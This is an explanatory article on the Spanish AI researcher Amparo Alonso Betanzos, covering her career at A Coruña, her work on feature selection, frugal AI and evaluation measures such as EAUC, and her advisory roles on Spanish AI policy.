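# Amparo Alonso Betanzos: career, research and views on artificial intelligence

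## Who is Amparo Alonso Betanzos, and how did her career develop?

María Amparo Alonso Betanzos is a computer scientist born in 1961 in Vigo, in the Spanish region of Galicia. She works at the University of A Coruña as a full professor of artificial intelligence (AI) and computer science, and coordinates the university's AI laboratory, LIDIA. Most of her current research is in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs find patterns in data instead of following rules written by people.

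She is also a familiar public voice for AI in Spain. She was president of the Spanish Association for Artificial Intelligence (AEPIA) from 2013 to 2021 and a member of the government's Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence (CAIA) from 2020 to 2025. Several online biographies still describe her council seat as current. In 2026 she received the José García Santesmases prize, one of Spain's National Informatics Prizes.

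### From chemical engineering to medical AI

Alonso Betanzos trained as a chemical engineer before she moved into computing. She took both her degree and her doctorate at the University of Santiago de Compostela, in Galicia. A short biography by the regional government, the Xunta de Galicia, lists two research posts outside A Coruña, one in Santiago's department of applied physics and the other at the Medical College of Georgia in the United States.

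Her early papers show roughly how she changed fields. *Publicaciones en las que colabora con Amparo Alonso Betanzos*, the Universidade de Santiago de Compostela's list of her work with its systems laboratory, includes four papers from 1989 and 1991 on monitoring patients. One describes ESTER, a program to help doctors wean patients off a mechanical ventilator. The other three are about monitoring mother and fetus, and two of those concern a program called FOETOS.

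ESTER and FOETOS were expert systems, the kind of AI that dominated the 1980s. To build one, programmers question specialists, write down what the specialists know (usually as rules of the form "if this, then that"), and have the program apply those rules to each new case. Chemical engineering is probably closer to this work than it looks. A chemical engineer learns to keep a process within safe limits by reading its instruments, and monitoring a patient on a ventilator is a roughly similar problem, because several signals change over time and somebody has to decide when to step in. This connection is inferred from the papers, and it would also explain why a chemical engineer was at an American medical school.

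By 1992 she was working with people at A Coruña. The Universidade da Coruña's *Publicaciones en las que colabora con Alejandro Pazos Sierra* lists two conference papers from that year, written with Pazos Sierra, who is now a full professor there. One presents PATRICIA, an expert system for managing patients in intensive care. The other uses a "connectionist" approach, or neural network, to predict how a pregnancy will turn out. A neural network is a program that adjusts itself to examples, so she was already trying out systems that learn from data while still building rule-based ones.

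Her medical work continued for some years. A second list, the Universidade da Coruña's *Publicacións nas que colabora con María Amparo Alonso Betanzos*, covers her papers with Mariano Cabrero Canosa, another A Coruña lecturer. It includes a 1994 paper on developing NST-EXPERT from a research prototype into a system for use in the field, and a 1995 paper on digitizing paper charts of fetal heart rate. These joint papers place her among A Coruña's researchers from the early 1990s, but they don't establish when the university hired her.

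In 2017, twenty-six years after the last FOETOS paper on the Santiago list, she published with the Santiago systems laboratory again. The work was on oil spills at sea and used feature selection, the choice of which measured variables a learning program should use. Feature selection had become a large part of her research by then.

She was a full professor (*catedrático*, the highest rank in the Spanish university system) at A Coruña by 2003, and may have obtained the rank earlier. On 1 May of that year, the official state gazette, the BOE (2003), listed her with that rank as substitute secretary of one of the committees that would judge candidates for a series of university posts.

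### LIDIA, CITIC and her university posts

LIDIA, short for the Spanish for "research and development laboratory in artificial intelligence", is a research group in the department of computer science, within the university's Faculty of Informatics. It also belongs to CITIC, the university's research centre for information and communication technologies, which brings together groups from across that field. A researcher such as Alonso Betanzos therefore teaches in the faculty and does her research through the centre.

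Coordinating a group of this kind in a Spanish university is mostly scientific leadership. The coordinator typically sets the lines of research, leads or approves funding applications, supervises doctoral students, and represents the group to the university and outside partners. Alonso Betanzos has also run a department, which is a separate, administrative job with a fixed term.

In its annual report for 2025, CITIC (2026) describes an agreement with the provincial council of A Coruña to bring AI into education, and a growing role in public policy on AI and quantum computing. It also lists Alonso Betanzos among its researchers who sit on committees that manage and evaluate research in Galicia and in Spain as a whole.

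The fullest list of her university posts is in the speaker's biography that AEPIA published for its 2024 conference:

- Vice-dean of the Faculty of Informatics and coordinator of its Erasmus student exchanges, 1999–2005
- Coordinator of the intelligent systems specialty in the master's degree in computer science, 2006–07
- Director of the department of computing, 2007–09
- Coordinator of the master's degree in bioinformatics for health sciences, 2016–17
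- Deputy to the rector (the head of the university) for artificial intelligence, 2019–2023

She spent most of a decade in faculty administration, in the vice-deanship and the department post, well before she led AEPIA. The last post instead made her responsible for AI across the whole university, and it overlapped with the end of her AEPIA presidency and her first years on the government's council.

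She is also "Prof. II" in the Department of Psychology at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), according to its staff page *María Amparo Alonso Betanzos*. In Norway that title means a part-time professorship, usually about a fifth of a full post, held alongside a main job elsewhere.

Part of her research simulates how people make decisions, which helps explain its connection to psychology. In *Amparo Alonso*, an interview for the insurer Mapfre, Villalba mentions Alonso Betanzos's part in SMARTEES, a European project that modelled how far a city's population would accept a new policy. Such models need a theory of why people change their minds, which psychologists can provide.

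Her biographies give different counts of her publications. AEPIA's, from 2024, gives "more than 270" articles, books and book chapters, while the NTNU page gives "over 200". The NTNU page is undated, but it mentions an academy membership that began in October 2023, so it can't be much older than AEPIA's and may be newer. Both counts cover the same kinds of publication, and both biographies put her research projects at more than 30. The most likely explanation is that "over 200" is an old round number that nobody updated. The AEPIA figure is the better one to use, as a count for 2024.

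### The Royal Academy of Sciences

Sources give two dates for her entry into Spain's Royal Academy of Exact, Physical and Natural Sciences (RAC), one for her admission and one for the ceremony. NTNU dates her admission to October 2023, and CITIC (2023) announced on 10 November that she had just become a corresponding academician. The ceremony took place in Madrid on 6 March 2024. According to the invitation, *Inteligencia Artificial verde y responsable* (Real Academia de Ciencias Exactas, Físicas y Naturales, 2024), she would give a reception lecture and then receive her diploma. Her subject was "green and responsible" AI, meaning AI that uses less computation and energy and that people can also judge by its fairness and transparency.

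Corresponding members of a Spanish royal academy rank below full members, though they are not necessarily younger or less accomplished. Full members, the *académicos de número*, hold a limited number of permanent seats and govern the institution. The academy also elects scholars as corresponding members, who take part in its work without holding one of those seats. Corresponding membership is an honour, but it does not give Alonso Betanzos a chair in the academy.

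Three academicians, Enrique Castillo, José Bonet and José Duato, nominated her, according to CITIC's *Amparo Alonso joins the Real Academia de Ciencias Exactas, Físicas y Naturales* (2024). That notice places her in the "exact sciences section", but the academy's invitation came from its section of mathematical sciences, which is probably the one she joined. CITIC also noted in 2023 that the academy advises the government on science policy, and that her election helped the academy's efforts to improve its gender balance.

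### Prizes

Her first major award came in 1998. AEPIA and the academy call it the Helena Rubinstein–UNESCO "Women in Science" award, while the Xunta de Galicia calls it the L'Oréal-UNESCO prize and adds that 1998 was its first year. These are almost certainly the same prize, since L'Oréal owns the cosmetics brand Helena Rubinstein and the programme later became famous as L'Oréal-UNESCO. "Helena Rubinstein–UNESCO" is the safer name for 1998 because the biographies that accompanied her own lectures use it.

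According to two biographies, she won the award in Spain and was a finalist at the European level. The Xunta's note is less exact and refers to an international prize, which could suggest that she was one of the programme's worldwide laureates.

Several Galician honours followed. She received a Galicia TIC award (TIC is the Spanish abbreviation for information and communication technologies) for digital innovation in 2004 and another for her professional career in 2019. In 2020 the newspaper group Correo Gallego named her Galician of the year, and the Xunta gave her its María Josefa Wonenburger Planells prize, named after a Galician mathematician, for women with outstanding careers in science. The prize's standard seems high, since the 2026 award went to a leading European researcher in radiotherapy, according to *Yolanda Prezado receives the 2026 María Josefa Wonenburger Award*, published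 by CiMUS, a biomedical centre at Santiago. In 2023 the professional college of computer engineers in Galicia made Alonso Betanzos an honorary member.

AEPIA gave her its distinction in 2024, three years after she had stepped down as its president. Because she had led the association, the award is not a fully independent judgement of her work. It came with a plenary talk at the association's conference, "Towards a more sustainable AI", in which she returned to the theme of her academy lecture.

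Alonso Betanzos won a National Informatics Prize in 2026. The Spanish computing society SCIE has awarded these prizes since 2005, and since 2018 it has presented them with the BBVA Foundation, the research and culture foundation of a large Spanish bank (Fundación BBVA, 2025). They go to researchers, public bodies and companies that have worked to study, strengthen and spread computing. The call for the 2026 edition, reproduced in the Universidad de Jaén's *Premios de Investigación Sociedad Científica Informática de España* (2026), lists four categories. Hers recognises a whole career and is named after José García Santesmases, a physicist who built some of Spain's first computers.

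Nominations closed on 31 March, and the news of her award came out on 15 July. According to Rivas Núñez (2026), in *La catedrática de la UDC Amparo Alonso, Premio Nacional de Informática*, the jury cited her long record of teaching and research in AI, her part in explaining and promoting the subject, and her pioneering contributions to AI that is "scalable, explainable and sustainable".

A scalable method still works when the data grow very large. An explainable one lets people see why it gave a particular answer, and a sustainable one limits the computation and energy it needs. The jury linked these qualities to new machine-learning methods that take account of the dimensionality of the data (how many variables there are for each case), the transparency of the process and the efficiency of the model. Researchers have traditionally judged a model mainly by how often it is right, and the jury's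 point was that her methods are designed for more than accuracy. In its reported reasons, the jury did not single out any particular algorithm or paper.

She collected the prize at a ceremony where she called for AI that people can understand and control (Código Cero, *Amparo Alonso recibe o Premio Nacional de Informática José García Santesmases*, 5 November 2026). The other national prizes that year went to José Hernández-Orallo, Javier García Zubía and INSITU, a company that grew out of the University of Vigo.

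## What has she contributed to AI research?

Alonso Betanzos is best known for her work on feature selection, which means deciding which variables a learning program can do without. Her later work on "green" AI grew out of the same idea, that a program can often do as well or better with less. She has also examined how researchers should measure AI, beyond counting how often it is right.

### Feature selection

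Gene-expression data show why the choice of variables matters. A microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes at once, but a study may include only a few dozen patients. With so many genes and so few patients, some genes will match the diagnosis by chance. Suppose ten thousand genes were each switched on or off at random in ten patients. Each gene would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the diagnosis in all ten, so about ten genes would look like perfect tests for the disease, even though each would have only a 50% chance of matching the diagnosis of an eleventh patient.

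Selection methods fall into three types. A filter scores every variable with a statistic, such as its correlation with the diagnosis, and keeps the best ones before any learning starts. It is fast, but the choice doesn't depend on which learning program will use the variables. A wrapper trains the program repeatedly on different sets of variables and keeps the set that works best. This takes far more computation and, with few patients, can still select variables that match the diagnosis only by chance. An embedded method selects variables during training. Some programs, for example, give each variable a weight, drop the variables with the smallest weights, and train again.

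Variables can also contain the same information. For example, suppose there are eight patients, the first four of whom are ill, and three genes, each either active or inactive. A doctor wants a test that uses only two of the genes.

| Gene | Active in patients | Correlation with illness | Correlation with gene A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 0.77 | – | – |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 0.77 | 1.00 | −0.23 |
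| C | 3, 4 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.43 |

Ranking the genes by their correlation with the illness picks A and B. But B is a copy of A, so the pair misses patient 4, just as A alone does. A method that penalises redundancy also starts with A, then subtracts each remaining gene's correlation with A from its correlation with the illness. B's score falls to −0.23, so the method picks C, although C is the weakest of the three on its own. If the doctor calls a patient ill whenever A or C is active, the doctor classifies all eight patients correctly. The well-known mRMR filter works this way, though it usually uses a more general measure of shared information than correlation.

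*A review of feature selection techniques in bioinformatics* (Saeys and colleagues, 2007) explains that selection also helps scientists by keeping the original variables, whereas some other ways of shrinking data blend them into new ones. A biologist can then check whether the chosen genes make sense.

Alonso Betanzos did much of this work with Verónica Bolón Canedo and Noelia Sánchez Maroño, both also at A Coruña. With real data, nobody knows for certain which variables matter, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found them. Bolón-Canedo, Sánchez-Maroño and Alonso-Betanzos (2013), in *A review of feature selection methods on synthetic data*, therefore used eleven artificial datasets in which they knew which variables mattered. They made the task harder with noise, redundant variables, variables that matter only in combination, and too few cases. They compared seven filters, two wrappers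 and two embedded methods.

No method was best in every test. The most dependable was a filter called ReliefF, which compares each case with its nearest neighbours and gives higher scores to variables that differ between the classes. One embedded method also did very well but was sometimes too slow to use. A weakness of ReliefF is that it does not remove duplicates, so in the example above it would keep both A and B.

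A year later the three worked with J. M. Benítez and F. Herrera on real gene data. In *A review of microarray datasets and applied feature selection methods* (2014), they surveyed the methods and the datasets that researchers used most, and ran well-known methods on those datasets. They wanted to give other researchers a common basis for comparison rather than pick a best method. They also wanted to warn them about problems in the data, such as one class having far more patients than the other, or a laboratory collecting the training and test samples under different conditions. RNA sequencing has since largely replaced microarrays, and both reviews are now mainly of historical interest as guides to the methods, but the warnings still apply.

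Morán-Fernández, Bolón-Canedo and Alonso-Betanzos later tested feature selection on ten artificial datasets in *Do we need hundreds of classifiers or a good feature selection?* (2020). They found that the choice of learning program made less difference once they had removed the useless variables. The effect may well be smaller on other data, because artificial datasets with many useless variables are a favourable test for feature selection.

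### Green and frugal AI

A program that uses fewer variables also needs less memory, time and electricity. In undated slides on frugal AI, which is designed to work well with limited resources, Alonso Betanzos puts reducing the number of variables first in her list of ways to use less data. She contrasts frugal AI with "red" AI, which makes progress by adding data, hardware and money.

The first part of her programme is better data. Besides dropping variables, she recommends active learning, in which an algorithm selects the cases it would learn most from for people to label, and few-shot learning, which uses only a handful of examples. The second part is smaller models. A developer can adapt an existing model to a new task instead of training one from scratch, or store its numbers with fewer digits. She has also used low-precision arithmetic in feature selection, her old field.

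She also proposes edge computing, in which a device such as a phone or sensor runs the model itself and doesn't have to send everything to a data centre. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model and send back only their updates, which helps to keep personal data private. Whether computing on the device saves energy depends on the case, since a data centre may do the same calculation more efficiently than a thousand phones.

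In her slides, she reports that training one large model used 1.3 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide. These figures match published estimates for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, so they are a poor guide to current models. She also sees a risk to democracy and to countries' control over their own technology if only a few companies can pay for the leading models. At a 2024 business event, she made the point more optimistically: "Innovation doesn't have to be expensive" (CITIC, *Researcher Amparo Alonso Advocates for Sustainable and Effective AI for Social Development*, 2024).

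### Will AI use 30% of the world's energy?

In the abstracts of two 2024 lectures, one for the Real Academia de Ciencias Exactas, Físicas y Naturales and one for AEPIA, she said AI could account for over 30% of the world's energy use in 2030. Neither abstract gives a source for the figure. According to CITIC's *Amparo Alonso participates in GECCO 2025 with a keynote on efficiency* (2025), she repeated it in July 2025 at GECCO, a conference on evolutionary computation, this time saying AI could reach that share if current trends continued unchecked.

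The figure is almost certainly wrong, and by a wide margin. AI runs on electricity, which makes up only about a fifth of the energy that the world's homes, vehicles and industries consume. Even if AI used all of the world's electricity, it would account for less than 30% of that energy.

She may have meant electricity, but her figure would still be far too high. In April 2025 the International Energy Agency projected that all data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, just under 3% of the world's electricity and less than 1% of its energy. AI accounts for only part of that, because data centres also store files, stream video and run ordinary business software. AI may well have grown faster than the agency expected, but data centres would need roughly ten times the projected amount to reach 30% of the world's electricity.

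Her case for frugal AI does not depend on that figure. Data centres cluster in a few places, so even a small share of global electricity use can strain a local grid. A model that does the same job with less computation is also cheaper to run.

### Measuring AI beyond accuracy

Her chapter "De la precisión a la responsabilidad" ("From precision to responsibility") is about measurement. It opens *Ingeniería de la inteligencia artificial responsable* (2026), a book she edited with Daniel Peña, Pilar Poncela and Carles Sierra for the Spanish research foundation Funcas.

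Alonso Betanzos argues that a model can do well on accuracy or average error and still discriminate, waste energy or give answers that nobody can explain. She also sees this as a legal problem, because the European Union's AI Act requires assessments of risk and social harm, and in her words what cannot be measured can hardly be governed. She says fairness has several measures, though mostly for data in simple tables, while explainability and accountability have none that are objective and widely accepted.

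She slightly overstates the Act when she writes that it requires systems to be verifiable for qualities such as sustainability and social responsibility. The Act puts its heavier duties on high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and leaves environmental sustainability mostly to voluntary codes.

Her evidence is four studies from LIDIA, her own laboratory, all with her colleague Jorge Paz-Ruza as first author.

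### Predicting toxic users

Platforms usually remove abusive comments after users post them. In *Predictively Combatting Toxicity in Health-related Online Discussions through Machine Learning*, Paz-Ruza, Alonso-Betanzos and colleagues (2025) instead tried to predict where a user would become abusive. They took users who had commented in Reddit's coronavirus community in March 2021 and collected their comments across the site over six months. After cleaning the data, they had 625,673 comments (her chapter gives 620,673, probably a slip) by 25,893 users in 331 communities.

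The program learns a list of 128 numbers for each user and another for each community. To make a prediction, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. It can therefore make predictions for a user and a community that never appear together in its training data, as long as each appears there in other pairs.

In the test, it caught 84.9% of the toxic pairings and correctly cleared 81.0% of the others. Predictions based on each user's own record caught only 24.1% of the toxic pairings. Alonso Betanzos describes the predictions as right more than 80% of the time, which is true but makes the tool sound more reliable than it would be for decisions about individuals. Only 3,993 of the 28,501 pairings in the test were toxic, so a 19% error rate on the rest produced many false alarms. The published counts imply that only about 42% of the pairings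 it flagged were toxic, so a platform that kept every flagged user out of the community in question would mostly exclude people who would have behaved well.

The test was also easier than predicting next month's behaviour. A pairing can include many comments from different days, so the researchers held back some pairings without regard to date and showed that the program can fill gaps in a record.

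An automatic classifier, Detoxify, labelled the comments as toxic or non-toxic. In the same chapter, Alonso Betanzos warns that many moderation models penalise certain languages, styles and vulnerable groups. If Detoxify does this, the new program has learned to do the same, and its good scores would not reveal the problem. That would support her argument about measurement but weaken her own example.

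### Photographs as explanations

The second study is about recommender systems, which suggest restaurants, films or products. *Sustainable Transparency in Recommender Systems* (Paz-Ruza, Alonso-Betanzos and colleagues, 2023) presents BRIE, a program that adds a photograph uploaded by another customer to a recommendation. The photograph is chosen to suit the user, so someone who always photographs desserts might see the restaurant's cheesecake.

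Earlier programs, ELVis and MF-ELVis, treated the task as a yes-or-no question of whether a user would have taken a given photograph. BRIE instead learns to rank photographs by preference. In each round of training, it receives one photograph by the user and one by somebody else, and adjusts itself so that the user's photograph scores higher. It draws new comparison photographs every round, so it doesn't need to store a large prepared set.

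Her chapter reports tests on TripAdvisor data from Gijón, New York and London. The main score, AUC, is the chance that the program ranks the user's real photograph above another photograph of the same restaurant, so 0.5 is no better than chance. BRIE scored 0.643, 0.677 and 0.665 in the three cities, compared with 0.596, 0.637 and 0.629 for ELVis. Training BRIE emitted about a quarter as much carbon dioxide as training ELVis and about half as much as training MF-ELVis.

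These improvements are real but tiny in absolute terms. The chapter's charts show training emissions in grams, on a scale that reaches about 100 for London. Large savings would have to come from large models, and BRIE doesn't show that the same method would work on them.

It is also unclear how much BRIE explains. It chooses a picture based on the user's tastes, without access to how the recommender selected the restaurant, so the picture may be persuasive without making the system more transparent. The researchers also did not ask users whether the photographs helped them or made them trust the system more. Alonso Betanzos accepts part of this criticism, saying that the study introduces no new measure and that existing ones do not capture what users need from an explanation.

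A follow-up, *Sustainable techniques to improve Data Quality for training image-based explanatory models* (Paz-Ruza, Esteban-Martínez and colleagues, 2024), looked at the training data. Treating every photograph by somebody else as a bad explanation misleads the program, because some may be good ones. The researchers therefore kept as bad examples only the photographs that differed clearly from the user's own, which shortened training by up to 60%. This technique and two others, which added altered or AI-generated pictures, improved results by up to about 5%, although BRIE itself gained little.

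### Ranking genes from incomplete labels

Eating less without becoming malnourished lengthens life in several animals, and biologists want to know which ageing-related genes are involved. An earlier program learned from the genes with a proven link and treated all the others as having none. But for most of the others, nobody had found a link yet, and the program was supposed to find those undiscovered links.

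Data of this kind require "positive-unlabelled" learning, in which the program has confirmed examples of one class but none of the other. In *Positive-Unlabelled Learning for Identifying New Candidate Dietary Restriction-related Genes* (2024), Paz-Ruza, Freitas and colleagues worked with 986 genes, 110 of which had a known link. They first looked for reliable negatives, meaning genes whose closest neighbours, judged by shared biological pathways, nearly all lacked a known link. They then trained a classifier on the 110 known genes and these negatives, leaving out the doubtful genes.

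The gain in accuracy was small. The best F1 score, which is higher when a program finds more of the linked genes and raises fewer false alarms, rose from 0.522 to 0.537. The new method did clearly worse in one of four combinations of data and classifier, scoring 0.381 against 0.450. Computation improved more, with emissions about 40% lower in the best combination, because the program had fewer examples to learn from.

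The researchers did no laboratory work to check the new candidate genes, but looked for support in the literature. The evidence there on one candidate, IRS1, was mixed, since mice without the gene still adapted normally to eating less. Alonso Betanzos writes in her chapter that later work in fruit flies confirmed both IRS1 and IRS2, though she gives no reference. Flies have one counterpart to these two human genes, so this is probably a single finding. IRS2 was also on the earlier program's list, so the finding can't be credited to the new method alone.

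### EAUC, a measure for unusual cases

The last of the four studies, *Beyond RMSE and MAE* (2024), is the only one that offers a new measure. In it, Paz-Ruza, Alonso-Betanzos and colleagues examined programs that predict a number for a pair, such as a viewer's rating of a film or a drug's effect on a type of cancer cell. They found that the predictions lean towards the averages of the two members of the pair. The programs do well on typical cases and badly on unusual ones, sometimes worse than random guessing. A measure of overall error hides this because typical cases are much more common.

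EAUC stands for "eccentricity-area under the curve". For a user and an item, the expected value *m* is halfway between the user's average rating and the item's average rating in the training data. If *r* is the real rating and *p* the prediction, then:

- eccentricity *E* = |*r* − *m*|, or how unusual the rating is
- error *e* = |*p* − *r*|

The next step is to sort the test cases from least to most eccentric, plot error against eccentricity, and take the area under the curve. Dividing by the square of the rating range keeps the result between 0 and 1:

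EAUC = Σ ½ (*E*ⱼ − *E*ⱼ₋₁)(*e*ⱼ + *e*ⱼ₋₁) ÷ (highest rating − lowest rating)²

Lower is better. (One legend in the paper squares the error, which must be a slip, since the result would no longer fit the 0-to-1 scale. The algorithm in the same paper uses the absolute error.)

For example, a viewer might give nineteen films 5 stars and one film 1 star, an average of 4.8. If every film has an average of 4.2, *m* is 4.5, and the eccentricity is 0.5 for each 5 and 3.5 for the 1. Program X always predicts 4.5. Program Y predicts 4 for the films the viewer loved and 2 for the one they hated.

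| Program | Error on each 5 | Error on the 1 | Root mean squared error | EAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.92 | 0.375 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.188 |

X is better on the usual measure, root mean squared error (RMSE), but Y is much better on EAUC because it predicted that the viewer would dislike that film. If the models were predicting drug doses, most people would prefer Y.

The example also shows a weakness in EAUC, which gives weight to the range of eccentricity rather than the number of cases, so one odd rating decides most of the score. If the viewer pressed the wrong button, X gets a worse score for failing to predict an accident. Some leaning towards the average is also unavoidable, because any forecaster with incomplete information, even the best possible one, will guess too high on cases that turn out very low.

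The researchers tested the measure on six datasets covering films, cancer drugs, international trade and small loans. On the loan data, from the lending site Kiva, random guessing scored better on EAUC (0.408) than the best trained model (0.440), although the model's overall error was far lower. EAUC would usually not have changed the choice of model, though. On four of the five datasets where the researchers compared several trained models, the one with the lowest RMSE also had the lowest EAUC or tied for it, and on the fifth the difference was within the variation between runs. EAUC is therefore more useful for showing how badly all the models handle unusual cases than for choosing between them.

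A developer can also lower EAUC in a way that makes predictions much less accurate overall. On Netflix ratings, one simple correction cut EAUC from 0.354 to 0.253 but raised RMSE from 0.826 to 1.186, which is worse than predicting *m* every time. A gentler correction seems a better compromise, with an EAUC of 0.307 and an RMSE of 0.879. Paz-Ruza and colleagues recommend using the two measures together.

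They also present EAUC as a measure of fairness, which is more debatable. It contains no information about sex, income or any other group, and having unusual taste in films does not make someone a victim of discrimination. EAUC can point to people whom a model serves badly, but somebody still has to find out who they are and whether the poor service matters.

### Can anyone govern what they cannot measure?

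The four studies support Alonso Betanzos's claim that a single accuracy score leaves out important things better than they support her claim that governing AI requires new measures. The energy results count against the second claim, because the researchers estimated the gene study's emissions with CodeCarbon, a free program that already existed. The field lacks the habit of using such tools, or a requirement to do so. A new measure would help most with explainability, but the photograph study doesn't provide one. Alonso Betanzos says that the cases are not a complete framework. All four come from one group, and none includes a trial by a regulator or an outside auditor.

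Governments also regulate many things without a score. The AI Act bans some uses, such as social scoring, and requires records and human oversight for others. Measurement matters most where the law sets a standard that is a matter of degree, such as requiring a high-risk system to be "appropriately" accurate. An inspector then needs a number, but the Kiva result shows that a model with a respectable average error can still do worse than guesswork on unusual cases.

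## What did she do as president of AEPIA and as a government adviser?

Alonso Betanzos led AEPIA, the learned society of Spain's AI researchers, for eight years, and has advised the Spanish government since 2018. The government bodies she has joined give opinions, which ministers can ignore. The public record shows which bodies she sat on, but rarely what she argued for there or whether anyone acted on it.

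### President of AEPIA, 2013–2021

AEPIA, founded in 1983, runs a national conference, CAEPIA, every two or three years. It also gives prizes, including some for doctoral theses, and represents Spanish researchers in EurAI, the federation of Europe's AI societies.

Alonso Betanzos was one of eight editors of the proceedings of the 2013 conference in Madrid. Another was Alicia Troncoso, of Pablo de Olavide University in Seville, who succeeded her as president in September 2021. Her biographies contain little about the presidency. The one AEPIA published when it gave her its distinction in 2024 and the one La Moncloa, the Spanish prime minister's office, published in April 2026 give only the dates of her term.

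Verónica Bolón Canedo, her close colleague in A Coruña and co-author on feature selection, was AEPIA's secretary from 2018 to 2021, the last three years of Alonso Betanzos's presidency.

Interest in AI soared around the world between 2013 and 2021, and a Spanish AI society would have gained attention under almost any president, so it would be easy to give Alonso Betanzos too much credit for what happened in these years. The European AI conference also went to Santiago de Compostela in 2020, although the pandemic moved it online. But according to La Moncloa's biographies, Senén Barro, a former rector of Santiago's university, chaired the organising committee. Alonso Betanzos may well have helped as AEPIA's president, but that is a guess.

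Her presidency of AEPIA probably helped her become a government adviser. All three of her advisory roles from 2018 to 2020 began while she was president, and a ministry that wants to consult AI researchers will naturally turn to their association.

### Spain's research strategy for AI

She first served in a working group on AI at the Ministry of Science, Innovation and Universities. According to NTNU, the group "collaborated in drafting" Spain's strategy for AI research, development and innovation. Her biographies date this to 2018, when the group was working, and the ministry published the strategy in March 2019.

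The strategy set six priorities for the government: to organise AI research better and measure its effects, to choose areas to concentrate on, to help research reach companies and the public, to train more specialists, to improve the supply of data and computing, and to study the ethics of AI. The strategy guided research policy and placed no legal duties on companies that build or use AI.

This is a stronger credit than most of her others because the group helped write a document that the government adopted. She shares that credit with the rest of the group, and the biographies don't attribute any passage or priority to her.

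### The reserve list for the EU's expert group

Also in 2018, the European Commission set up a 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI, mainly to write ethical guidelines and recommend policies and investments. The guidelines were published in 2019. Their requirements included human oversight, transparency and attention to the environment, which later became common themes in European AI policy.

Alonso Betanzos was on the group's reserve list, which the Commission keeps of candidates it considers suitable to replace members who leave. Being on the list does not make her a member of the group or an author of its guidelines. According to AEPIA's biography, she has been on the list "since 2018", but the group finished its work in 2020, so her place has had no practical meaning for years.

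### The Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence

Her post on CAIA was more substantial. The government created the council in 2020 to advise the ministry in charge of digital policy, and she was a member from that year until 2025. Its members were outside experts who advised on the government's AI plans but could not pass rules, inspect companies or block a policy.

Spain's National AI Strategy came out in the council's first year and covered the economy and public services as well as research. Alonso Moral (2025), an AI researcher in Santiago, describes its aim as a framework for AI that is inclusive, sustainable and centred on citizens. Alonso Betanzos also favours these themes, but they were common in European policy by then, so the resemblance is poor evidence that she shaped the text.

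CAIA also had a small part in choosing who would oversee AI in Spain. In 2023 the government appointed the governing board of AESIA, the Spanish agency for the supervision of AI. ESMARTCITY (2023), a Spanish news site, reported that CAIA and another body would jointly propose one board member, an expert from outside the government. Six seats went to officials from three ministries, so the experts had little say on the board.

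She stayed on CAIA for about four years after she left the AEPIA presidency, which suggests that she held the seat in her own right rather than as AEPIA's representative. Others served for less time, such as Francisco Herrera, a professor at Granada who had also worked with her on gene data and was a member from 2021 to 2023.

### The Research Ethics Committee

Since 2023 she has been a member of the Spanish Research Ethics Committee, attached to the science ministry. The committee advises on professional ethics in all fields of research and draws up principles for codes of good practice. Hospitals, universities and research centres have their own ethics committees, which normally decide whether a particular experiment may go ahead.

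La Moncloa still listed her as a member in April 2026. A computer scientist is useful to the committee because researchers in most fields now use AI to analyse data or write, but the biographies don't mention any committee opinion that she drafted.

### HispanIA 2040

Alonso Betanzos is one of twelve outside experts listed as collaborators on *HispanIA 2040* (2025), a government report on how AI could help Spain with long-term problems such as an ageing population and low productivity. The others include Herrera, academics from other universities, and managers at Google and Microsoft. The Oficina Nacional de Prospectiva y Estrategia, which studies the country's future for the prime minister, produced the report. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez attended its launch in Madrid on 20 January 2025.

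Most of the report's advice is about getting more people to use AI. It recommends better training, more computing power, public data that different services can share, Spanish AI models, and more help for small and medium-sized companies. Only about 8% of these companies used AI at the time, and the report sets targets of 25% by 2030 and 75% by 2040. It also recommends protecting privacy, making algorithms transparent, and seeking an international agreement that keeps autonomous weapons under human control.

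The office also quantified the benefits, but some of its figures are weakly supported. For example, it estimated that AI could cut waiting times for specialist doctors by 22 days. According to an endnote, the office had no specific data on how specialists spend their time, so it extrapolated from family doctors. Surgeons spend their time very differently from family doctors, so the estimate is best read as a rough guess.

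A bigger problem is the report's forecast of how capable AI will become. In the prologue, Sánchez writes that artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human abilities, will probably not exist this century. He calls the delay good news because it gives governments time to legislate. In the introduction, the office says most experts agree that an AI able to replace and control people will not arrive this century. But in an endnote to that sentence, it acknowledges that some leading experts expect AI to surpass humans at every economically relevant task within 5 to 20 years.

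"Most experts" was a poor description even then. In a survey published a year earlier, the combined forecast of 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Progress since January 2025 has made the report's forecast look much worse. The forecast also affects the report's advice, since a government that expects to have the rest of the century to prepare will plan differently from one that may have a few years.

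It is unclear how much of this is Alonso Betanzos's work. CITIC's *HispanIA 2040 Sets Priorities for Ethical and Sustainable AI* (2025) credits her with contributing "as an expert to the drafting", while La Moncloa lists her in the "advisory team", a role that could range from writing pages to commenting on them. The list of collaborators does not match names to chapters. The Oficina Nacional de Prospectiva y Estrategia says on its web page about the project that its staff used ChatGPT and Copilot to look for promising uses of AI and to improve the prose.

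One of the report's recommendations, for research into "green algorithms" and for smaller, more sustainable models, is close to her own programme of frugal AI. She may have suggested it, but many other researchers were making the same argument by 2025. The forecast about general intelligence appears under Sánchez's name and the office's, so it would be unfair to hold her responsible for it.

### The Santiago seminar of November 2025

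On 7 November 2025 she spoke about the Spanish AI strategy at a seminar in Santiago de Compostela. The archdiocese organised the seminar, titled "Ethics and AI: Does it change or transcend the human being?", and more than 200 people attended, many of them from business. This was presumably the strategy the government adopted in 2024, a short-term plan to build up Spain's computing power and language models, spread the use of AI, and keep that use ethical.

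CITIC's *Amparo Alonso analyses the Spanish Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) says that she analysed the strategy and that her talk covered governance, knowledge, education and values, but not whether she thought the strategy was good, well funded or likely to work. The conclusions it reports are shared by all four speakers, who agreed, as almost anyone in Spanish AI policy would, that AI should centre on people and needs robust governance, education in critical thinking, and cooperation between scientists, lawyers and citizens.

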